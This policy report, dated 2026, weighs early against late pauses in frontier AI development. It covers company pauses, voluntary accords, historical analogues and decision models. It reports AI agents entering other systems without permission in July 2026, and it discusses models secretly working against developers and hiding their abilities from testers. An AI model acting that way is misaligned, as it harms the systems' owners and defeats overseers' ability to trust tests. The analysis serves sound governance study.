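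On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive set out new voluntary measures in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). They included a delay to pretraining, the long and expensive first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities from a huge collection of data. According to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and better protect its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy).

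Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic had acted "proactively". If so, this is the clearest example of restraint before harm in 2026. But the delay came four months after the break-in at Hugging Face, when both companies had reason to worry about what a more capable model might do, so the earlier harm may have made the decision easier.

UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research was exempt from the delay and would recover some of the lost time. Anthropic had moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to security and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 other employees. Amodei said the company would extend the delay if its security was still inadequate in January.

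Anthropic also introduced a rule that, for 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make later models more capable. Safety and security research is exempt, and Anthropic decides which projects qualify.

Outsiders cannot easily check any of this. The Tech Trenches post argues that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, and that the company alone will decide when its preparations are good enough. The post also gives one reason to believe the delay is real. Anthropic disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in the prospectus it filed on 26 October, before selling shares to the public, and a false statement there would carry legal risk.

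How much the delay set Anthropic back is also disputed. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. For a company three months ahead, a six-week delay would use up nearly half the lead. But Anthropic kept selling new products, launching one model in September and two more on 9 November. Its shares rose about 7% on the morning the delay made headlines, though they were joining major stock indexes that day, which would have pushed up the price anyway.

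### The employees' letter, the essays and the White House accord

During the summer, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow frontier AI development if necessary. Amodei and Pachocki signed, and their companies endorsed the letter within hours, according to Fortune (2026). Unlike most of the 2023 signatories, these people worked for the companies that would have to slow down. They also asked for less, seeking the means to slow development later rather than an immediate halt.

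Some people in the industry thought the letter directly caused the training pauses, but OpenAI said in August that it had slowed down because of the July incident, the tests of Astra and rapid progress in its research. The letter may have made a pause easier to defend inside the companies, but the break-in had already given OpenAI reason to stop some of its work.

Amodei published the first part of *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, that democratic governments and industry jointly govern the pace of AI, and that the United States seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls. He did not want a general pause, and in November he still described one as "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, disagreed and called for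 a general pause as soon as possible.

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies, which included OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed to internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary and no law enforces it. Trump refused to slow development, and the Associated Press reported that he vowed never to "stifle" AI. Days earlier, his government had agreed with China on a channel for reporting AI incidents, but that agreement committed neither country to a pause.

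The promise to admit outside evaluators was an early test of these voluntary commitments. On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The blogger thezvi welcomed the agreements in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but argued that they gave less access than Altman had promised.

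Apollo's arrangement with OpenAI shows how such a check might work. A team of six will spend four months inside OpenAI, studying whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would catch them. The team will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information but cannot suppress a finding just because it is unfavourable. A similar arrangement could one day help verify a pause, if the evaluators also had the right to see which training runs were under way.

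In his November essay, Amodei turned to legislation because he thought voluntary measures would not reach every company. He proposed mandatory risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, and limits on how fast developers could train or use new models. One limit would make each laboratory wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to build the next one, compared with Anthropic's own 14 days.

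Hours later Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed adjustable limits on how far superintelligence could exceed human abilities. The Greek report *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (InfoCom, 2026) explains that companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before their models crossed a set level of capability. OpenAI did not settle who would enforce this. It suggested basing the levels partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, but Pachocki acknowledged that the scores are hard to compare between laboratories and miss some kinds of improvement. The proposal therefore faces the problem of deciding when one system is more powerful than another, which the 2023 letter did not address.

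OpenAI also said that its pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it had paused without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. Each company had stopped on its own terms while the others were free to continue, which limited how long any of them was likely to wait.

### The four dates

OpenAI's pauses followed real but limited harm: its agents had entered systems without permission. The pauses came before the larger harm people feared, such as a far more destructive attack or a permanent loss of control. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra's release and Anthropic's pretraining delay were meant mainly to prevent that larger harm. The public appeals of 2023 and 2025 also came before it, but they have no date of restraint because no laboratory stopped in response. The accord has none either, because it set no pause.

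| | Unauthorised access by AI agents | A far larger attack or loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Credible warning | By March 2023, in general terms | By March 2023, in general terms; 7 August 2026 from OpenAI's tests of Astra |
| Harm publicly visible | July 2026 | Has not occurred |
| Attribution | By August 2026 | Has not occurred |
| Restraint | July to 1 October 2026 for OpenAI's main pauses; by 31 August 2026 for Anthropic's suspended tests and training | The same pauses; September 2026 for the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra; November 2026 for Anthropic's pretraining delay |

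## The case for and against pausing AI early

The pauses of 2026 lasted only weeks, and most followed incidents or test results that the companies already knew about. A longer, general pause would have to start while experts still disagree about whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Supporters and opponents both cite earlier technologies, so their arguments depend partly on how closely those technologies resemble AI.

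### How well the past cases fit AI

*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a study for the research organisation RAND, compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. Vermeer chose these four mainly because influential people had already proposed governing AI in the same ways. Sam Altman, for example, had suggested a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency for AI.

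Vermeer finds that none of the four matches AI completely. Like nuclear weapons, the most capable AI takes rare equipment and expertise to build, has civilian and military uses, and strikes some experts as a threat to human survival. But nuclear controls focus on things inspectors can find and count, such as fissile material and missiles. A finished AI system is software, and nobody can take back a stolen or published copy.

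Encryption is the closer match in that respect, and its history is discouraging. In the 1970s the US National Security Agency tried to stop public funding of cryptography research and warned an engineering society that a symposium would break arms export rules. The agency had more success after 1979, when it consulted academics and they accepted limited security reviews. The government restricted exports of strong encryption for about two decades, but the agreement broke down as banks, hospitals and online shops came to depend on the technology. The government lifted most of the restrictions within a few years of a critical National Academies report in 1996. Determined users had obtained strong encryption anyway, and the weak versions that companies made for export left security flaws that researchers were still finding in 2023.

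This history is a better argument against trying to control finished models than against pausing the training of new ones. Training frontier models still takes enormous numbers of specialised chips, which governments can find and count. Vermeer warns that controlling chips may fail if people can eventually build dangerous models on ordinary computers.

Vermeer concludes from the history of genetic engineering that a moratorium on AI is unlikely to succeed without consensus about the risks. He notes that even many signatories of the 2023 letter ignored it. However, the biologists of 1974 had less consensus than this suggests, agreeing only that an unproven risk justified delaying a short list of experiments by a few months. AI developers might reach a similar agreement without first settling how dangerous AI is, but they would have to give up much more. Vermeer also thought an alarming incident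 could change the outcome. Two companies stopped some of their work after the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, which partly supports his view, but no general pause followed.

Matthijs Maas wrote in his 2022 Verfassungsblog essay that AI lacks, or has only weakly, the features that helped countries and institutions hold back alone in the past. AI has no long, unprofitable development path, because developers can sell each new model on the way to a more powerful one. No single institution owns the technology either, though DARPA, the US military's research agency, controlled an earlier attempt. In the early 1990s it ended a ten-year programme to develop "machines that think" and moved the money to more practical computing. Public aversion, the third feature on Maas's list, has probably grown since he wrote, given how widely the public supported the 2023 request for a pause.

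The precedents also divided people who took the dangers of AI seriously. *Pause For Thought* (Alexander, 2023) summarised an online debate about pausing AI that the Center for Effective Altruism, a charity, hosted in September 2023. One participant, Gerald Monroe, offered to bet up to $1,000 that nobody could name a very powerful technology with immediate profits or military uses that the world had effectively banned in the past 150 years. David Manheim, who wanted international limits on AI, suggested CFCs and human cloning but admitted that neither was exactly what Monroe had in mind. Monroe had the stronger case, because CFCs were profitable but had little military importance, and few people wanted cloning. However, his test is stricter than a pause requires, because a pause need not be permanent.

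| | Frontier AI | Most similar case | Least similar case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of developers | A few leading companies, with others close behind | CFC producers in 1987 | Heritable editing, which any skilled laboratory could attempt |
| Profit | Companies already sell it widely | CFCs; leaded petrol by the 1970s | Mirror bacteria |
| Military value | Governments expect a strategic advantage | Nuclear weapons; gas in 1915 | CFC sprays |
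| Substitutes | Existing models for many uses, nothing equal to the next generation | CFC coolants, whose substitutes were still in development | CFC sprays |
| Verification | Large data centres are visible, but the work inside them is not | Underground nuclear tests | Nuclear tests in the atmosphere |
| Warning of danger | Some dangers appear in tests and incidents, others might not | Ozone loss over Antarctica | Blinding lasers, whose effects doctors understood in advance |

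Frontier AI is most like CFCs in its small number of leading producers, and most like nuclear testing in the rivalry between states. A general AI pause would demand both commercial and military sacrifices, and none of the earlier restraints that held demanded both. The Montreal Protocol did not require governments to give up a military advantage, and the partial test ban did not close down a profitable industry.

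### Reasons to act before the evidence is in

Delaying restraint gives vested interests time to become entrenched, as they did with leaded petrol. A company that has built data centres and signed up customers has more to lose from a halt than one that is still experimenting. Yet AI companies have become more willing to pause even as their stakes have grown. No laboratory stopped in 2023, but OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some training in 2026, after incidents involving their own agents. Evidence can therefore increase companies' willingness to pause faster than investment reduces it. Those pauses were brief, though, and left the companies' existing products on sale, so they are weak evidence of whether either company would accept a long one.

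Another reason to act early is that the warning may come too late. Chlorine over Antarctica rose for decades before anyone noticed an effect on ozone, which then collapsed. AI might have a similar threshold when a system becomes able to deceive the people who test it. So far there has been more warning with AI than with ozone, because the agents that broke into other systems in 2026 did limited damage and investigators could study what had happened. But a system that hid its abilities would produce the same test results as a safe one, so passing tests is weak evidence that a system isn't deceiving its testers.

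Supporters of early action also point out that governments can tighten a modest agreement later. The Montreal Protocol's regular reviews helped them turn a 50% cut in CFCs into a phase-out. In the comments on Belrose (2023), *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, Manheim argued that even failed treaties can be useful. His example was the Kellogg–Briand Pact of 1928, which was meant to outlaw war and did not prevent later wars, but in his view still led to a huge change. He conceded that a stronger objection would be that weak treaties can stand in the way of better ones. The partial test ban, for example, removed much of the public pressure for a complete ban. An early agreement on AI would be easier to improve if it included dates for review and a procedure for changing the limits.

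Manheim did not want an immediate halt. He thought nobody could yet monitor or enforce one, and that a halt by a single company or country would give an advantage to the least responsible developers. He wanted governments to begin at once by tracking computing power, clarifying how existing laws apply to AI and committing to negotiate international rules. Treaties take years to negotiate, so this preparation has to start long before a pause. Preparation is much easier to defend than an early pause, because it would still be useful if the danger turned out to be small or the pause came late.

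### Weak evidence and false alarms

Weak evidence makes it hard to win support for a pause, especially from the people who would have to stop. According to Alexander, the organisers of the 2023 debate could not find anyone to argue for the simple six-month pause in the Future of Life Institute's letter, even though many participants had signed it. He called the letter a "watered-down compromise" between people who wanted different things. Most of them expected companies to need more than six months to prepare for their next big training run, so the pause might not have delayed anything.

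The best reply is that people can justify a precaution without proving the danger if the precaution requires little sacrifice. The DNA pause of 1974 and the American ozone law of 1977 both addressed risks that had not been proven. Neither precedent gives much support for a long halt to the main work of a large industry. They support a short or narrow pause to answer a stated question better than an open-ended one.

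A warning that appears to be wrong can also make people less willing to listen next time. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) describes two ways this could happen with AI. If governments pause too early, people might conclude that the pause was pointless and refuse another when it is needed. If governments ignore calls for a pause and no catastrophe follows, the people who warned of one might lose credibility. Bostrom, a philosopher, helped bring these dangers to wide attention with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, so he has no obvious reason to exaggerate the drawbacks of warning about them.

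The recombinant DNA pause is evidence against the fear that people who raise a false alarm will lose their credibility. The warning proved to be a false alarm, yet Berg and Baltimore still had the standing to help lead the appeal on heritable editing forty years later. Their pause had been short and narrow. The swine flu campaign of 1976 is less reassuring, because the response was vast and carried risks of its own. How much credibility people lose after a false alarm therefore probably depends on how burdensome the response was and how readily its supporters admitted the mistake.

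### What researchers can learn during a pause

Researchers may learn less about dangerous AI systems if a pause begins before those systems exist. Belrose argued that alignment researchers had nothing resembling a general intelligence to study before OpenAI launched its language model GPT-3 in 2020, and that their theories from that time achieved little and in some cases misled the field. She expected the same to happen during a pause. Another participant, Daniel Filan, replied that Bostrom's 2014 book got some things right and described something like the direction that research later took.

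Many participants in the debate concluded that developers should save a pause for later. Alexander calls this the "surgical" pause. It would begin just before someone built dangerous AI, when researchers had the most informative models to work with, and last as long as the more careful developers could reasonably wait. In a post collected in *AI Pause Debate 2023*, an anonymous researcher at a major laboratory similarly proposed conditional pauses. Developers would agree in advance to stop when tests found a certain dangerous ability, and to continue only after showing they could control it. This should win broader support, because nobody has to give up anything until the tests produce a bad result.

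A surgical pause requires someone to recognise the right moment, and Alexander admits that this may be impossible. Its supporters therefore advise acting well before the danger seems close, which gives up some of the advantage over an early pause. Governments can also work out how to inspect data centres, and developers can fix their security, without more advanced models. OpenAI, for example, found security flaws during its September 2026 pause that it had missed while working at full speed.

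### Bostrom's case for a short, late pause

Bostrom's paper gives the most detailed argument for waiting until late to pause. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and he expects that a superintelligent system under human control could prevent most of those deaths.

In his simplest example, people have on average 40 years left to live without superintelligence. With it, everyone might have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If building it has a chance *x* of killing everyone at once, average life expectancy still rises as long as (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40. By this measure, people should accept any risk below about 97%.

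That calculation only compares building superintelligence immediately with never building it. Bostrom then lets people wait while safety research reduces the risk. Let *D* be the risk of disaster today, *k* the rate at which research reduces it, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ the yearly death rates before and after superintelligence. The best waiting time is then:

*t* = (1/*k*) × ln[ *D*(*m*₀ + *k*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁) ]

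If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is not to wait. With a starting risk of 20%, the formula gives these waiting times:

| Reduction in risk each year | Best waiting time |
|---|---|
| 1% | None |
| 10% | About 8 months |
| 50% | About 2.6 years |
| 90% | About 1.3 years |

The longest waits are justified when research moves at a moderate pace, because waiting achieves little if research is very slow and the work is soon done if it is very fast. A higher starting risk also justifies a longer wait. A risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year would justify waiting for more than nine years.

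A more elaborate version of the model separates the time before anyone can build such a system from the time between building it and releasing it widely. Bostrom assumes that safety research speeds up sharply for a few weeks or months once researchers have the finished system, stays fast for about another year, and then slows down. Under most of his assumptions, the best plan is then to develop the system quickly and pause for some months or a few years before releasing it. He also adds safety tests, which change the best plan from a fixed release date to a rule that developers release a system that keeps passing and hold back one that keeps failing. The tests he imagines can identify a terrible system but cannot reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk.

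This conclusion depends largely on the assumption that safety research speeds up so late. If researchers could learn nearly as much from earlier models, developers would have less reason to hurry towards the finished system. Bostrom also assumes that developers can keep a dangerous system contained while they study it. The July 2026 break-in, which involved an unreleased model, casts doubt on this.

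The paper also counts only the interests of people alive today. Bostrom noted in earlier work that even very long delays could be best if one also cares about future generations and the delay makes human extinction less likely. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he wrote that he would not argue that the narrower view is correct. In *Full Speed Ahead*, Haggstrom reads the paper as mostly favouring a rush to superintelligence, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58 and fears that AI will kill him before he reaches 65. By Bostrom's reasoning, older people should generally prefer an earlier launch because they have less time to wait for a cure, but only if they expect the launch to go reasonably well.

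### Rivals and the surge afterwards

A pause that binds only some developers can help the others catch up. According to Alexander, a country or company that wants to stay ahead can pause for slightly less than its lead, so a developer two years ahead could stop for almost two years. Bostrom thinks that today's leading developer is only a few months ahead. He still finds a pause by the leader relatively attractive, because it needs no new authority to enforce it and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But a few months may not be enough to solve a hard safety problem.

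The companies that care most about safety are also the most likely to stop. Belrose feared that less careful researchers would move to countries without a pause, or stay at home and secretly train models on computers abroad. *We’re Not Ready*, an essay on pausing and company safety policies, similarly argues that if a badly designed rule depends on honesty, people who worry about the risks may leave AI development while others race ahead, and safety work may fall further behind.

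These are good reasons to include all the leading developers, which may be possible because there are few of them and they depend on large, conspicuous data centres. Monroe thought a pause was out of the question but believed governments could list every site with more than 10,000 advanced chips and check what was running there. Bostrom suggests that if the United States and China were about level as dangerous systems approached, both could suspend large training runs for a limited time and let inspectors verify that their biggest centres were idle. Vermeer adds that an international agency should assure other countries that they can share the benefits without building frontier AI themselves. This assurance would serve some of the same purpose as the fund that helped poorer countries replace CFCs.

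The nuclear test moratorium preserved an American lead, and it suggests that a rival that is behind may refuse to pause. China could object to an AI pause that kept American companies ahead, and American companies could object to one that gave Chinese companies time to catch up.

The collapse of the nuclear test moratorium in 1961 led to a rush of explosions, and critics of an AI pause expect something similar, which they call "compute overhang". Chips keep improving during a pause, and companies may keep buying them, so the first models trained afterwards can be much more powerful than the last ones trained before it. If the computing power available for training doubled every six months, for example, it would grow sixteenfold during a two-year pause. Developers would then advance in one step as far as they would otherwise have gone in four, with less opportunity to find faults along the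 way. Bostrom adds that society would miss the chance to get used to the models in between.

A carefully designed pause could reduce the surge that follows it. Governments could cap the size of the first training runs afterwards and raise the cap in stages. Companies might also buy fewer chips if they could not train larger models, though they could still use chips to serve existing models to customers. People would keep learning from those models. The objection is strongest against a short pause with a fixed end date and no plan for restarting, which is roughly what the 2023 letter requested.

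After the debate, Manheim believed that the participants differed mainly in their predictions and much less in their values. Those who expected AI systems to behave well opposed a pause, and most of the others were open to evidence that a particular system was safe. If he is right, better safety tests could bring the two sides closer.

### When waiting to learn favours caution

In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed whether to develop a natural area when development would be permanent and nobody yet knew how valuable the area would be. They showed that if people cannot undo a step and expect to know more later, keeping the choice open has a value of its own. Claude Henry, who studied the same kind of choice independently that year, called this the irreversibility effect. Comparing only the average gains and losses of going ahead today leaves this value out.

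Suppose a new technology is equally likely to be safe, bringing a gain of 10, or dangerous, bringing a permanent loss of 8. Releasing it now is worth 1 on average. Waiting a year reduces the gain to 9 but reveals whether the technology is safe. People would then release it only if it was safe, so waiting is worth 4.5 on average.

Waiting is better here because people learn during the year whether the technology is safe. If they learned nothing and released it anyway, waiting would be worth only 0.5. Waiting would also be worth less if the delay might become permanent even for a safe technology, and if the chance of that exceeded about 78%, immediate release would be better.

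Christian Gollier, Bruno Jullien and Nicolas Treich showed in 2000 that the prospect of better science does not always justify more caution today. They studied risks that build up over time, as pollution does. People who expect to know more later also expect to respond better later, which can make early sacrifices seem less necessary. In their basic model, early prevention should increase only if people's "prudence" is more than twice their aversion to risk. Prudence means how strongly an uncertain future makes someone save now.

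The irreversibility effect seems to favour an AI pause, since nobody could undo human extinction or recall a dangerous model that had spread, whereas a government could end a pause whenever it chose. But pauses can last longer than their supporters intend. Matthew Barnett, another participant in the 2023 debate, warned that a temporary halt to AI could continue indefinitely. His example, the ban on nuclear tests above ground, is a poor one because the voluntary halt of 1958 collapsed and the lasting ban came from a separate treaty. The American restriction on heritable editing fits his argument better, since it was supposed to be a stopgap and Congress has kept renewing it for more than ten years.

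Belrose worried most about the power needed to enforce a global ban. In the comments on her essay, she put the chance of tyranny at roughly 30 to 40% if such a ban worked, compared with a 1 to 2% chance of catastrophe from alignment failure. Manheim replied that the answer depends on whether she meant a world authority with its own military or an ordinary treaty with inspections. No past arms treaty has led to global dictatorship, and Alexander thinks such agreements are far more likely to fail because governments refuse to sign them or ignore them. He takes the milder danger of permanent obstruction more seriously, citing how hard it has become to build houses in California.

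A successful pause would also cause permanent losses. If advanced AI could cure a fatal disease, people who died of it during the pause would never benefit. Both choices could therefore do irreversible harm, so irreversibility favours a pause only to the extent that extinction or a lasting loss of control would be worse than the delay. Most people would probably accept that either would be worse than a short delay, but this is harder to accept if the delay lasts decades.

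### A model of early and late pauses

The model below is this report's own illustration and uses invented numbers. It compares an early pause, which begins before anyone knows whether the danger is real, with a late pause, which begins only after a warning.

| Symbol | Meaning | Early pause | Late pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| *H* | Loss if the danger is real and nobody acts | 100 | 100 |
| *s* | Chance that developers agree to the pause and keep to it | 0.2 | 0.5 |
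| *r* | Share of the loss that the pause prevents | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| *c* | Cost of the pause | 2 | 5 |

Two more quantities matter. The chance that the danger is real is *p*, and *q* is the chance that, if it is real, a warning comes in time for a late pause. The expected values, with *E* for early and *L* for late, are:

Early value = *s*E(*p* × *r*E × *H* − *c*E)

Late value = *p* × *q* × *s*L(*r*L × *H* − *c*L)

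An early pause has downsides whether or not the danger is real. A plan to pause only after a genuine warning avoids those downsides unless the warning comes, but it provides no protection if the warning never does.

If there is a 10% chance that the danger is real, the early pause is worth 0.2 × (3 − 2) = 0.2 and the late pause is worth 3.75*q*. The early pause is worth more only if *q* is below about 0.053, meaning a warning would arrive in time in fewer than about one case in nineteen. If the chance of danger is 30%, the early pause is worth 1.4 and the late pause is worth 11.25*q*, so the early pause is worth more only if *q* is below about 0.124.

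Greater worry about AI therefore does not by itself make an early pause the better choice, because a greater danger also makes a late pause more valuable. Even if the danger were certain, the early pause would be better only if *q* were below about 0.15. How well the early pause works has a larger effect. If it were as likely to hold as the late one (0.5) and prevented 60% of the loss, then with a 30% chance of danger it would be better whenever *q* was below about 0.71. The original numbers favor a late pause unless warning is very unlikely, but someone who thinks developers would keep to an early pause, and that it would do much of the same good, could reasonably prefer an early one.

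The model leaves out rivals, a surge in development after the pause, and false warnings at a late stage. It also assumes that a failed attempt at an early pause has no downside, and it treats the two pauses as alternatives, although governments could attempt both. An early pause might make a later one easier by setting up inspections and getting competitors used to cooperating, or it might make a later one harder if it looked like a false alarm.

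Using the same numbers, with a 30% chance of danger and an even chance of timely warning, an early attempt is worth adding unless it reduces the chance that a late pause will hold from 50% to below about 38%. If the chance of danger is only 10%, the late pause's chance of holding must stay above about 45%, so a much smaller drop after a false alarm would make the early attempt not worth adding. Both calculations ignore any overlap in the losses that the two pauses would prevent.
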